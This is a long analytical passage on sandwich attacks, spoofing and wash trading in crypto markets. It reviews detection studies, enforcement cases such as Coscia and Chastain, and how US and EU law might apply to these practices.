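Researchers identify sandwich attacks by their trading pattern, because transactions on the ledger are not labelled as attacks. Heimbach and colleagues looked for a trader that bought a token in a pool and, within five blocks on Ethereum, sold an amount within 1% of what it had bought. At least one other wallet had to buy the same token between those two trades, and they counted that wallet as a victim. They then kept only bots that made at least 100 such patterns, profited on at least 60% of them, and used at least a quarter of all their swaps for them.

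The last step matters because busy traders buy and sell in the same pool all day, and other people's trades fall between theirs by chance. Gogol and colleagues collected more than 54,000 sandwich-shaped patterns on five second-layer networks between January and September 2025 and concluded that about 95% failed basic economic checks. In a real sandwich the attacker sells roughly what it bought, but in most of these patterns the two trades differed in size, and the typical pattern lost money after network fees. Most of the bots involved produced the pattern in fewer than one in a thousand of their transactions.

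Heimbach and colleagues in effect infer a bot's purpose from the share of its swaps that look like attacks, as investigators infer a trader's intent from repeated cancellations. Their count depends heavily on the threshold they set for that share. For orders in Ethereum's public mempool, they count 1.79 million sandwiches with the 25% threshold, 2.74 million with a 10% threshold and 0.76 million with a 33% threshold. Most of the drop between the 25% and 33% thresholds comes from a single bot, whose 985,291 apparent attacks account for 29% of its swaps.

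The method also misses attacks by occasional attackers and attacks in pools outside the largest exchanges. On Solana, some attackers buy from one wallet and sell from another, and the method links the two only if the first wallet transfers the tokens to the second on-chain. When several people trade between the attacker's purchase and sale, as in 36% of the Solana cases, the data do not show which trader was the target.

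Another weakness of studies of private orders is that they identify those orders using incomplete archives of the public mempool. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) counted 2,932 sandwiches of private orders on Ethereum in November and December 2024. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer, and attribute part of the difference to outages in one archive that made public orders look private.

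### How common the attacks are

ESMA's figures run to January 2025. On Ethereum, sandwich attacks had brought in an average of $16.8 million a month in revenue since December 2022, compared with $20.2 million for arbitrage, and sandwich revenue was falling. On Solana, one program carried out 1.55 million sandwich transactions in the 30 days to 5 January 2025 and made a profit of $13.4 million. ESMA warned that such data were sparse and that sources used different definitions.

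Heimbach and colleagues have since covered the three years from July 2023 to June 2026:

| Chain and type of order | Sandwiches | Bots | Profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $383.4 million |
| Ethereum, public orders | 1.79 million | 195 | about $10 in a typical attack |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $901,069 |
| Ethereum, private orders | 30,607 | 7 | $622,358 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $3,031 |
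| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | 0 | |

The two sets of figures do not match exactly. The Solana program described by ESMA averaged more than 51,000 transactions a day, while Heimbach and colleagues found an average of about 46,000 attacks a day by all bots between June 2024 and early 2025. The difference may be due to different definitions of a sandwich.

Sandwich attacks on Solana have continued despite penalties for validators accused of helping attackers. Jito, a company that supplies software to validators, ran a temporary public mempool on Solana until March 2024. Attacks peaked at 125,169 a day just before Jito closed it. The Solana Foundation and large staking pools then withdrew financial support, in three rounds, from validators they held responsible for sandwiches. The share of attacks in the blocks of validators with unusually many sandwiches fell from 50% to 2%, but attackers adapted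 by spreading their sandwiches over several blocks, as they now do with 96% of them. They still carry out about 20,000 attacks a day.

On Ethereum, all seven bots that specialise in private orders appear to belong to one operator. Their code is similar, and six of them ran in succession, with each handover taking place within a single week. This evidence does not show who the operator is.

Most individual losses are small. Mancino and Rezzoli put the median loss in their private cases at $26.85. They also followed 36,205 users after a first sandwich of a public order and found that, within 60 days, 37% had begun to use private routes and about 7.5% had stopped trading. Validators receive some of the proceeds even if they take no part in the attack. According to Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering*, network fees on these transactions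 account for nearly 15% of the MEV payments that validators receive.

### How attackers learn of private orders

Private orders are not publicly visible, so an attacker who targets one must have guessed or learned of it some other way. Heimbach and colleagues found that none of Ethereum's block builders, who see private orders in full, clearly had more than their share of these attacks. They also found that at least 62.7% of the victims' orders had passed through an order-flow auction, which shows pending trades to searchers.

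Two of the auctions, MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, hide part of each order, but a searcher can combine what they reveal. MEV-Share publishes a scrambled identifier for each order. MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys and withholds details such as the slippage tolerance. A searcher who watches both can scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and look for matches. A match shows that the order is real and may supply some of the missing details. Of the victims the study traced to an auction, 28% appeared in both auctions.

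A third auction, Blink, shows the full order to searchers it has approved and relies on them not to misuse it. Blink handled 62% of the traced orders, and one third of all traced orders appeared only in Blink's records. Approved searchers therefore had enough information to carry out these attacks, but this does not prove that any of them did so or passed the information on.

On Solana, sandwich victims are now concentrated among the users of a few trading apps. One app, Axiom, accounted for 41% of victims in the second quarter of 2025. Its users fell victim at least 13 times as often as their share of trading would suggest, or about half that when Heimbach and colleagues counted only sandwiches with a single victim. They could not tell whether the apps leak orders or their users trade more in small pools, which are easier to attack.

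Some attackers may not need to see the order. On Base, three wallets sold similar amounts of ether for a different token roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot placed its trades in the neighbouring blocks, apparently because it could predict the next sale. A trader who predicts an order from the public ledger is not misusing confidential information.

### The broker's duty to a client

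Front-running by a broker is unlawful because the broker owes the client loyalty. Grieve and Seira (2025) point out in *The Key Neutrality of Baselayer Markets* that a searcher who reads a stranger's order in the public mempool has no client. They were writing on behalf of Paradigm, an investment firm with a stake in the MEV software developer Flashbots, in reply to questions from an SEC commissioner. Paradigm therefore has an interest in light regulation, but US law supports its argument on this point. FINRA's front-running rule binds only FINRA's members and their staff, and the Johnson case shows that even a bank's client may struggle to prove a relationship of trust.

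An intermediary can still owe a duty of best execution. FINRA Rule 5310 requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to get clients the best price available. Grieve and Seira accept that a registered broker would owe this duty when it traded tokenised securities on a DEX for a client. The broker could breach it by knowingly sending the order to a public mempool where a bot was likely to sandwich it, if better routes were reasonably available. The broker would then be liable for its choice of route, but the rule would not apply to the attacker. Courts have so far held that wallets and trading websites that do not hold customers' assets are not brokers.

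Under MiCA, firms that transmit or execute clients' orders must stop their employees from misusing information about those orders. All firms licensed under MiCA must also act honestly and in their clients' best interests. Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes say it is unclear which participants in a blockchain network count as such firms, and whether "misuse" can include trading ahead of an order that is already public. A trading app that drafts and sends its users' orders looks more like such a firm than a validator does. ESMA warns that wallet providers, apps and private relays could channel users' trades to favoured parties for a fee without telling the users.

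### Pending orders as inside information

Trading on an order seen in the public mempool is a poor basis for an insider-trading case in the United States. Grieve and Seira argue that users choose to broadcast such orders to everyone, so a searcher who reads one does not obtain confidential information or breach a duty. EU law does not require a breach of duty, but inside information must be non-public. Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes call trading ahead of publicly visible orders "legally ambiguous" and note that anyone watching the mempool can do it.

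ESMA rejects the broader claim that front-running loses its meaning on a blockchain because transactions are public. Drawing on earlier work by Barczentewicz, it lists three groups with earlier or better information than everyone else:

- operators of the nodes or private relays that receive users' orders
- operators of the nodes that wallets and apps use to look up data on the chain
- operators of the apps and websites through which people trade

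The last two groups may learn of a trade that the user is planning but has not yet sent. ESMA's objection has also grown stronger as trades have moved out of the public mempool. According to Heimbach and colleagues, the share of Ethereum swaps that passed through it fell from 60% in mid-2023 to less than 20% by mid-2026, so Paradigm's argument about public information applies to a shrinking part of the market.

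MiCA's ban on insider dealing expressly covers anyone who has inside information because of "its role in" the ledger technology. This seems to include a builder, relay operator or validator that sees a private order and trades ahead of it. The order must still meet the general definition of inside information, which requires a likely significant effect on the token's price. A purchase of 20,000 USDC moves the price in the example pool by 2% but would barely affect the price of ether on large exchanges. Orders for thinly traded tokens meet this condition more easily, but MiCA does not cover tokens that nobody has asked a regulated platform to list.

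In the United States, the missing duty is most likely to be found in order-flow auctions. The operator reveals an order so that searchers can bid to trade after it. An approved searcher who instead trades ahead of the user betrays the trust on which the operator granted access. Legal scholars who analysed MEV under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 also concluded that sandwiching private orders is legally riskier than sandwiching public ones, because it involves a closer relationship of trust. A prosecutor would still have to prove where the attacker got the order, which Heimbach and colleagues could not do even with three years of data.

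Prosecutors can charge wire fraud instead when securities and commodities law may not apply to a token, but the reversal of the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, the NFT marketplace manager, has narrowed that option. The Second Circuit required confidential business information to have commercial value. According to the law firm Steptoe, it also rejected the trial judge's instruction that the jury could convict if Chastain's conduct departed from "traditional notions of fundamental honesty and fair play".

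To bring a wire-fraud case against a sandwich attacker, prosecutors must therefore show that the pending order was valuable property of someone the attacker defrauded, not just that the practice is unfair. The user of a private channel wants secrecy to get a better price, but that is not obviously a business use of the information. An auction operator has a stronger claim to a property interest, since searchers bid for the opportunities that its orders create. Under the Chastain ruling, it could therefore be easier to treat an order as property when it passes through an auction than when it goes straight to a builder. MiCA's ban on insider dealing does not depend on whether information is property.

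### Manipulation of the price

The remaining option is to treat the sandwich itself as manipulation, regardless of how the searcher learned of the order. Grieve and Seira argue that it lacks the elements of securities fraud. Courts ask whether trades send a false signal to the market, and a searcher makes real trades and risks its own money, unlike someone who trades with an accomplice. Ethereum has no rule that earlier orders go first, so a searcher who pays for priority is using the system as it works. They also argue that every sandwich stays within the slippage tolerance set by the user.

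The claim about risk is weak where a bundle protects the attacker. The point about tolerance also proves little, because a user who sets a tolerance of 2% accepts that the price may move before the trade executes, but does not necessarily agree to let someone move it deliberately. The example pool does support the argument about false signals. The attacker's first purchase raises the price to 2,040 USDC, and only the pool's program and the victim's transaction respond to it. By the end of the sandwich, the quoted price is within one dollar of where the victim's trade alone would have left it. The victim also signed the order before the attacker bought anything, so it is hard to show that the attacker meant to induce the victim to trade, as section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act requires.

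Other lawyers disagree. Vadlamani, in *The (Questionable) Legality Of "Maximal Extractable Value"*, compares sandwiching with spoofing and with "banging the close", in which a trader buys or sells heavily at the end of the day to move the closing price, and concludes that sandwiching violates at least two provisions of the Exchange Act and one SEC rule. The scholars who examined Rules 10b-5 and 180.1 are more cautious. They argue that a court could find sandwiching manipulative if it focused on how traders exploit privileged control over financial infrastructure. They see greater risk when a trader uses control over transaction order in another scheme, such as distorting the price that an oracle reports. They are not convinced that a ban on sandwiching would be good policy, because its wider effects are unknown.

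A US case would depend largely on which view of genuine trades the court adopted. If the court accepted, as in *Markowski*, that a trader's purpose can make real trades manipulative, the code of a bot that buys only when it detects a victim would be strong evidence. The code would prove little if the court required false information or a false impression of activity, as in *Colkitt*. For tokens that count as digital commodities, the CFTC's fraud rule raises the same question of whether real trades can be deceptive. The agency could instead allege price manipulation, which does not require deception, but it would have to prove that the attacker specifically intended to create an artificial price.

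EU law makes the case easier because a regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. The victim in the example pays an average of 2,060 USDC per ETH instead of 2,020, and a regulator could call the higher price artificial. The defence would be that a public chain has no natural order of trades against which to measure an artificial one, and that the effect on the price disappears almost at once. Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes expect the lack of a natural order to make MEV hard to classify. They note that ESMA, in a consultation on MiCA, gave the example of a miner or validator using a privileged position to front-run a transaction. They do not take this to mean that all MEV is market abuse, and they consider much arbitrage and liquidation likely to be lawful.

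In its 2025 report, ESMA proposed to identify harmful MEV by looking for unequal information and unequal power. On Ethereum, the builder usually has power over a block's contents, and an ordinary searcher can pay the builder to use it. ESMA's approach could therefore lead regulators to treat a sandwich as a joint act of the searcher who designs it and the builder who accepts it. The builder may reply that its software simply picks the most profitable bundles. Some researchers would rather remove the opportunity for sandwich attacks. *Time Is Money* (Chen, 2026), for example, proposes a new rule for ordering transactions.

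The UK has not settled the question either. ESMA reports that the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, observed in a 2024 research note that opinions differ on whether MEV raises concerns about manipulation. The authority said that answering the question requires understanding the context, behaviour, incentives and outcome.

### Why few cases reach court

These arguments remain largely untested. ESMA wrote in July 2025 that there had been "very few" enforcement actions or lawsuits aimed specifically at MEV. In 2024, Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes knew of no enforcement action in crypto markets specifically for misusing information about pending orders. The closest example they found was the CFTC's allegation that the crypto exchange FTX gave its sister firm, Alameda Research, faster access to its trading system, which might have let Alameda see some orders before anyone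 else.

According to Grieve and Seira, a victim who sued for securities fraud would have to show an economic loss and reliance on the deceptive act. The loss is fairly easy to calculate from the ledger, but reliance is harder to prove because the victim committed to the trade before the attacker acted. The victim would also have to find the person behind an address, usually to recover a few dollars. In the criminal case that ESMA cites as the first of its kind, prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with defrauding the operators of sandwich bots, and did not charge the operators.

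## Spoofing and other false orders

Spoofing depends on orders that never trade, whereas all the trades in a sandwich attack are real. The spoofer places an order, waits for other traders to react to it, and then cancels it. Other traders therefore have to see the order while it is still waiting to execute. Everyone can see the resting orders in an order book, but an AMM has no resting orders.

### A false order in a small book

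Suppose a trader wants to buy 5 ETH for less than the 2,001 USDC per ETH that sellers are asking. The trader posts a genuine order to buy at 1,998 and a false order to sell 200 ETH at 2,002.

| | Orders to buy | Orders to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 ETH at 1,999 | 10 ETH at 2,001 |
| Spoofer posts both orders | 10 ETH at 1,999; 5 ETH at 1,998 (spoofer) | 10 ETH at 2,001; 200 ETH at 2,002 (spoofer) |
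| Other traders react | 5 ETH at 1,998 (spoofer); 10 ETH at 1,996 | 10 ETH at 1,999; 200 ETH at 2,002 (spoofer) |
| After the purchase and the cancellation | 10 ETH at 1,999 | 10 ETH at 2,001 |

With the false order in place, the book shows 210 ETH for sale and only 15 ETH wanted. Other traders take this as a sign that the price will fall, so they lower their prices, and one of them sells 5 ETH to the spoofer at 1,998. The spoofer then cancels the false order and prices recover. Buying at 1,998 instead of 2,001 saves the spoofer 15 USDC. The spoofer can then run the scheme in reverse, with a small order to sell at 2,002 and a large false order to buy, and make 20 USDC on the round trip. Spoofers repeat the cycle many times because each cycle earns so little.

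The false order is fairly safe for the spoofer because a buyer would have to take the cheaper ETH first. If a large buyer arrived, the spoofer would have to sell 200 ETH for about 400,000 USDC, so the spoofer needs to be able to cancel quickly. Spoofers often spread false orders over several prices within milliseconds. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) notes that the traces of this manipulation often lie deep in the book, where other traders can see an order but are unlikely to trade with it.

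### *United States v. Coscia*

Congress banned spoofing by name in 2010, and Michael Coscia's conviction in 2015 was the first under the ban. In the appeal decision, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple explained that Coscia spoofed futures markets for about ten weeks in 2011, using two programs that Jeremiah Park had designed for the purpose. In each cycle, the program first placed a small order, sometimes for only five contracts. It then placed orders for fifty contracts or more on the other side of the book, at prices that moved step by step towards the small order's price.

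In one cycle, Coscia's trading program offered five copper contracts at 32,755, above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, and the five contracts sold. Next, the program bid 32,750 for five contracts and placed orders to sell 184, first at 32,770 and then at 32,765. It bought its five contracts and cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second and earned one tick, the smallest price step, on each contract. Coscia made $1.4 million by repeating the process tens of thousands of times.

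Prosecutors had to prove that when Coscia placed the large orders, he already intended to cancel them. Park testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, as soon as one of them partly filled, or once the small order had filled completely. Coscia said "That's just how it was programmed" when asked in a deposition why only the large orders had these safeguards.

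The trading data matched the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of the small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, while 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders did. The compliance director of Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), where Coscia had also used the programs, testified that traders normally use one order size with one cancellation rate, whereas Coscia used two sizes with very different rates.

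Coscia argued that the orders were real because anyone could trade against them and some people did. He also argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so the ban gave prosecutors no clear way to tell spoofers from other traders. The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the conviction and the sentence in August 2017.

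Judge Ripple answered the 98% argument by pointing to the trader's intent when placing the order. A fill-or-kill order, which cancels itself unless it trades in full at once, is lawful because the trader wants it to trade if that condition is met. Coscia intended his large orders not to trade at all. The court also held that these orders were deceptive even though they could be executed, because they created an illusion of market movement.

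US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of using an algorithm to spoof stock-index futures and causing the 2010 "Flash Crash" in US share prices, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. For spoofing in shares, the SEC relies on its general rules against manipulation and fraud, as it did in a June 2026 case against a trader named Wang, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

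### Pending swaps on an AMM

The closest thing to a resting order on an AMM is a swap waiting in the public mempool. Suppose a trader who holds ETH broadcasts an order to spend 200,000 USDC on more ETH from the example pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. Executing the order would raise the quoted price from 2,000 to 2,420 USDC. Other traders might buy first, expecting that rise, and the trader could then sell ETH to the pool at the higher price and cancel the pending order.

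Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and executes only one with each number. A trader can therefore withdraw a pending transaction by sending another with the same number and a higher fee, which normally displaces the first. The replacement costs a network fee, and it comes too late if a builder has already included the original.

This scheme would probably fool few people. The pool's price does not respond to pending trades, so the false order has to persuade someone watching the mempool, which most trades no longer pass through. Searchers also tend to bundle their own purchase with the order they are reacting to, so if that order disappears, the bundle has no effect and the price does not move. The scheme works only on bots that trade without this protection, which makes it more like a trap for bots than ordinary spoofing.

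A sender can also make a swap fail by demanding more ETH than the pool can deliver. This is even less convincing, because a searcher can simulate the swap and see that it will fail.

A trader who submits a purchase planning to replace it intends to cancel it before execution, which fits the idea of spoofing. However, the US ban does not cover this, because an AMM is not an exchange registered with the CFTC. The intent would also be hard to prove, since users often replace a stuck transaction just to raise its fee. A replacement that drops the trade after others have reacted to it is more suspicious. The ledger records only the transaction that executed, so investigators would need to get the original from someone who had archived the mempool.

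### Liquidity that disappears

A depositor can also mislead traders about how deep a pool is. If the depositor adds 9,000 ETH and 18 million USDC to the example pool, the quoted price stays at 2,000 USDC, but a buyer with 20,000 USDC now sees an estimate of 9.99 ETH on a website instead of 9.90. If the depositor withdraws before the purchase executes, the buyer receives 9.90 ETH, which is still within a 1% slippage tolerance. The purchase also moves the price further in the smaller pool, so the arbitrage profit available afterwards rises from 20 to 198 USDC before fees, and the depositor can try to take it.

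In this example the deposit gives a false impression of depth but does not suggest that the price will rise or fall. Some AMMs, such as Uniswap v3, let depositors confine their assets to a chosen price range. A large deposit of ETH just above the current price works much like a large sell order, so withdrawing it suddenly is closer to classic spoofing.

Planning to withdraw a deposit does not by itself show abuse. In just-in-time liquidity, a depositor adds assets immediately before a large swap and removes them right after it. The depositor wants the swap to use the deposit because that earns a fee, and the trader making the swap gets a better price. The US wording correctly excludes this practice if courts read "before execution" strictly, because the depositor withdraws after the trade.

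As Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes point out, the EU test of false or misleading signals in MiCA covers other "behaviour" as well as orders. A regulator would therefore not have to show that a deposit counts as an order, but would still have to show that traders could reasonably have taken the deposit as a sign of lasting depth.

### Matched orders that fail to settle

The best-measured example of traders deliberately making orders fail comes from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. Polymarket matches orders on a conventional server and settles them on a blockchain shortly afterwards. In between, a trader can block settlement by moving the necessary funds out of the account or revoking permission to use them. In *Ghost-Filled Orders*, Chen, Long and Su (2026) examined 1.8 million settlement transactions that failed between August 2025 and May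 2026. Of these, 97.2% failed because of something a user controlled, and blocking a settlement cost less than two cents on average.

Many of these failures were probably accidental or due to old account settings. To find deliberate ones, Chen and colleagues looked at 757,580 failures that users triggered in the last minute of a market or after it ended. Accidental failures should stop winning trades about as often as losing ones, but 94% of these saved the trader from a loss. Traders avoided $61.3 million in losses and missed $380,000 in gains.

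A test based on intent to cancel fits this conduct poorly, because the trader wants the order to settle if it wins and fail if it loses, and so may have no fixed intent to cancel when placing it. Ripple distinguished Coscia's orders from lawful ones on this basis. It is also unclear whether "execution" happens when the server matches the order or when the blockchain settles it. Fraud fits better, because the trader appears to accept a binding trade while secretly keeping a way out.

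Chen and colleagues also found 64,604 bursts of failures during active trading, and in 77% of them a single address caused at least nine-tenths of the failures. A burst can remove other people's orders from the book, because one bad order cancels every trade in the same settlement transaction. The next trader has to accept a worse price from whoever is left. Of the roughly 10,000 bursts with trades before, during and after, 64% coincided with a temporary spike or dip in the price. If the person causing the failures planned them from the start, this is much closer to spoofing. However, they found no clear link between the addresses that caused the failures and the traders who profited.

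Polymarket has since introduced wallets that require its cooperation to move funds, which makes the tactic harder for new users but gives Polymarket some control over their assets. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in three other prediction markets.

### False orders on Hyperliquid

Classic spoofing is possible on an order-book DEX. Hyperliquid, which *Public Trader Identity* (2026) describes as the largest DEX for perpetual futures, matches orders by price and then by time. It publishes every submission, cancellation and rejection with the wallet address responsible. *Herding or Racing?* (2026) uses similar data from another on-chain order book, which attaches an account identifier to every order and trade.

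The main recent case concerns oil contracts that the company Trade.xyz offers on Hyperliquid. Bloomberg published an analysis by Solidus Labs, a market-surveillance firm, on 28 October 2026. According to Vocemundi's *Trade.xyz* (2026), Solidus identified two accounts that had placed more than $170 million in suspicious orders between 8 and 10 March, mostly in a Brent crude contract. The accounts repeatedly placed large orders on one side of the book and cancelled them while trades went through on the other. On 9 March, for example, they cancelled about $17 million in sell orders and bought about $425,000 in contracts. Solidus estimated their profit over the three days at $119,000. It did not confirm that the owners intended to spoof, and nobody has publicly identified them.

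The accounts cancelled about $30 in orders for every $1 they traded. That ratio is weak evidence of spoofing, since a trader who cancels 98% of orders cancels 49 for each one that trades. The timing is stronger evidence, because Coscia's program also cancelled its large orders once the small one had filled. Anyone can use Hyperliquid's public data to check whether an account's large and small orders fill at very different rates. In Coscia's case, that comparison relied on the exchanges' records.

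Prosecutors would still lack a witness like Park unless they found the traders and their software, but such evidence may not always be necessary. In the UK, a tribunal upheld the Financial Conduct Authority's spoofing findings against three Mizuho traders without direct evidence that they had colluded. *Tribunal upholds spoofing decision despite no 'smoking gun'* concludes that trading patterns alone can be enough for UK regulators.

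Automated detection needs care because much of the activity that looks suspicious is routine. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) suggests looking for frequent cancellations, orders that retreat as the price approaches, and a book with far more orders on one side. Honest market makers also cancel often and move their orders when prices change. Howison (2026) found that almost 60% of 4.5 billion messages on Hyperliquid in one month came from rejected post-only orders. These orders are meant to wait in the book, so the exchange rejects any that would trade immediately. Counting failed orders would therefore flag a lot of innocent trading.

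In an earlier episode, in November 2025, a trader divided $3 million among 19 wallets and used it to bet that POPCAT, a thinly traded token, would rise. Halborn (2025), a security company, puts the size of the bets at more than $20 million, and Whale Alert's *Trader uses $3M to create buy wall, triggers cascading liquidations* (2025) puts it at more than $26 million. The trader then posted one order to buy about $20 million of POPCAT at $0.21, which helped push up the price, and later withdrew it. The price collapsed, and Hyperliquid forcibly closed many traders' positions. The trader lost the $3 million, and a pool of users' money that absorbs failed positions lost $4.9 million.

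Halborn treats this as a deliberate attack on the pool. That is plausible, but the trader may have meant to support the price and then backed out. Under the US definition, the order was a spoof only if the trader planned to cancel it when placing it. A single order is much weaker evidence of such a plan than Coscia's thousands, and the trader lost money, so the usual motive is missing unless they profited elsewhere.

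### Public records and the reach of the law

Hyperliquid argues that its openness deters misconduct, and in May 2026 it called itself a "uniquely hostile environment" for insider trading and similar abuse, according to *Hyperliquid Defends Platform as Oil Perpetual Volumes Hit $21bn* (2026). Openness helps outsiders find suspicious orders, and other traders can learn to ignore a wallet that always cancels its orders. But a spoofer can easily create new wallets and place the false order from one and the genuine order from another. In the oil case, more than seven months passed between the orders and the published analysis.

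The US spoofing ban covers only CFTC-registered venues, so it currently hardly applies to Hyperliquid. Dune's *Hyperliquid priced WTI while futures were shut* says that Hyperliquid blocks US users and that the CFTC has not approved its oil contracts. The CFTC could instead allege fraud or price manipulation, since the contracts are probably swaps. Coscia's fraud conviction supports the view that false orders are deceptive. The CFTC would also need to show a sufficient connection with US commerce, which was disputed in the Phillips case.

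The legal position would change if the same contracts moved to a registered exchange. In August 2026, Trade.xyz and the Hyperliquid Policy Center asked the CFTC for rules that would allow energy perpetuals in the United States (The Block, *Hyperliquid Policy Center, TradeXYZ urge CFTC to create path*, 2026). On 29 October, the day after Bloomberg published the spoofing analysis, ICE announced an investment in Trade.xyz to bring its contracts to the US market, subject to CFTC approval.

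In the EU, an oil perpetual would probably come under MAR instead of MiCA, because it is a derivative. MAR can apply to a contract on an unregulated venue if the contract's price depends on, or affects, the price of an instrument listed in the EU. A regulator could then fine the trader without proving that they intended to cancel the order.

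## Wash trading

Wash trading means trading with oneself or an accomplice to create a false appearance of activity. Unlike a spoofer, whose orders never trade, a wash trader completes the trades but ends up with almost the same holdings as before. On a DEX, these trades cost money and stay on the ledger with the addresses that made them, whereas a conventional crypto exchange can report trades that never happened. Cong, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Crypto Wash Trading* that fake trades made up over 70% of the reported volume on unregulated conventional exchanges.

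### Why traders fake volume

Many buyers find tokens through websites that rank them by recent trading. Gotbit, a firm that sold fake volume to token issuers, wrote code to get its clients' tokens onto one such site, CoinMarketCap, and then onto larger exchanges, according to *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm "Gotbit" and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. Some exchanges also waive their listing fees for tokens with high trading volume.

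The usual aim of wash trading is to sell to outsiders at a higher price. *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, quotes Liu Zhou, the founder of a firm called MyTrade, telling a prospective client that other buyers had to "lose money in order to make profit". Fake trades can also attract bots that buy whatever is trading heavily or copy wallets that seem to be doing well.

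Some exchanges pay traders rewards in the exchange's own token, in proportion to their trading volume. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024) compares four NFT marketplaces and finds that wash trades made up 94.5% of volume on LooksRare and 84.2% on X2Y2, but very little of it on OpenSea and Blur. The study attributes the difference to the reward schemes. A trader can profit from wash trading without misleading anyone if the rewards are worth more than the fees.

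### What it costs

At a fee of 0.3%, $1 million of self-trades costs $3,000. The trader needs much less than $1 million because they can reuse the same money many times. In the example pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a trader who buys ETH with 20,000 USDC and immediately sells it back receives about 19,881 USDC. The round trip costs 119 USDC and adds about 40,000 USDC to the pool's reported volume, so 25 round trips produce $1 million. Putting both trades in one transaction prevents an arbitrageur from trading in between and profiting at the wash trader's expense.

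The fee goes to the pool's depositors in proportion to their shares. A wash trader who owns 90% of the pool therefore gets back $2,700 of the $3,000, and one who owns the whole pool gets back all of it and pays only network charges. Owning the whole pool is realistic, because the issuer of a new token often supplies all the assets in its first pool.

Kaiko's *Data Reveals Wash Trading on Crypto Markets* (2024) traces four tokens whose issuers wash traded them. Each issuer created a token, put the supply into a new Uniswap pool with some ETH, and traded in the pool from several wallets. About ten days later, the issuer withdrew everything, including up to 22 times the original ETH. The gain had to come from other people who bought the token, since the self-trades only moved the issuer's own money around.

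Rewards can make wash trading profitable even without outside buyers. If an exchange pays rewards worth 0.4% of volume and charges a 0.3% fee, a trader earns $1,000 on every $1 million of self-trades, before network fees.

### Finding closed groups of traders

Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, made the first systematic study of wash trading on DEXs. They examined 8.9 million trades between 2017 and 2020 on IDEX and EtherDelta, two early exchanges with order books. Because users of an order book trade with each other, the ledger shows both the buyer's and the seller's address. The method has three steps:

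1. For each token, draw a graph in which every address is a point and every trade is an arrow from seller to buyer.
2. Find closed groups, in which the arrows lead from every address to every other and back again. Keep only groups that recur at least 100 times, since one loop could be a coincidence.
3. Add up each address's purchases and sales within a time window. Flag the trades if every address ends within a small margin of where it started. If not, drop the last trade and check again.

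Victor and Weintraud set the margin at 1% of the average trade, and used windows of an hour, a day and a week. Suppose address A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells 100 to C, C sells 99.5 to A, and A then sells 30 more to B. The net positions are:

| | A | B | C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four trades | −30.5 | +30 | +0.5 | 0.82 |
| First three trades | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 1.00 |

The four trades together fail the test, but the first three pass, so the algorithm flags those three and leaves out the last.

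Victor and Weintraud found $159 million in wash trades on two decentralised exchanges, EtherDelta and IDEX. Most of those on EtherDelta were the crudest kind, in which an address traded with itself, and about 10% of the tokens there had almost no genuine trading. On IDEX, 659 addresses made more than 213,000 wash trades. Victor and Weintraud call their total a lower bound because they used strict detection settings. Looser settings would find more wash trades but could also flag honest short-term traders who happened to trade with the same counterparty repeatedly.

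### Why pools need a different test

The graph method does not work on an AMM because everyone trades with the pool. Two accomplices who pass tokens back and forth never appear as each other's counterparties, and an honest trader who buys and later sells forms the same loop with the pool as a wash trader does. *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones* (2024) makes this objection to applying methods from NFT markets, where people trade directly with each other.

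An alternative is to look for addresses that trade in a pool and also supply its assets. Dune's *A-A Wash Trading Detection on Uniswap v2* describes a detector of this kind from the surveillance firm Solidus Labs. The method is simple, but *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones* points out that it misses anyone who moves the money through a few other wallets first.

*Exposing Stealthy Wash Trading on Automated Market Maker Exchanges* (Gan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) links wallets by tracing their ETH. Every address needs ETH to pay network fees, and a wash trader's addresses often get it from each other or from a common source. The method treats addresses linked in this way as one trader, although grouping addresses by owner has its own problems. It then looks for groups that buy and sell at almost the same time while their combined holdings barely change. In the paper's tests, the method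 found 95.9% of the pools with wash trading and correctly cleared 96.7% of the others.

*Market Quality of Automated Market Makers* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Technology Sydney, uses a simpler test that treats each address separately. For each hour, the test divides the address's net trading by its total trading and flags the volume if the result is below 5%. If an address buys $100,000 of a token and sells $97,000, its net trading is $3,000 out of $197,000, or 1.5%, so the test flags the volume. If the address sells only $80,000, the ratio is 11% and the test doesn't flag the volume.

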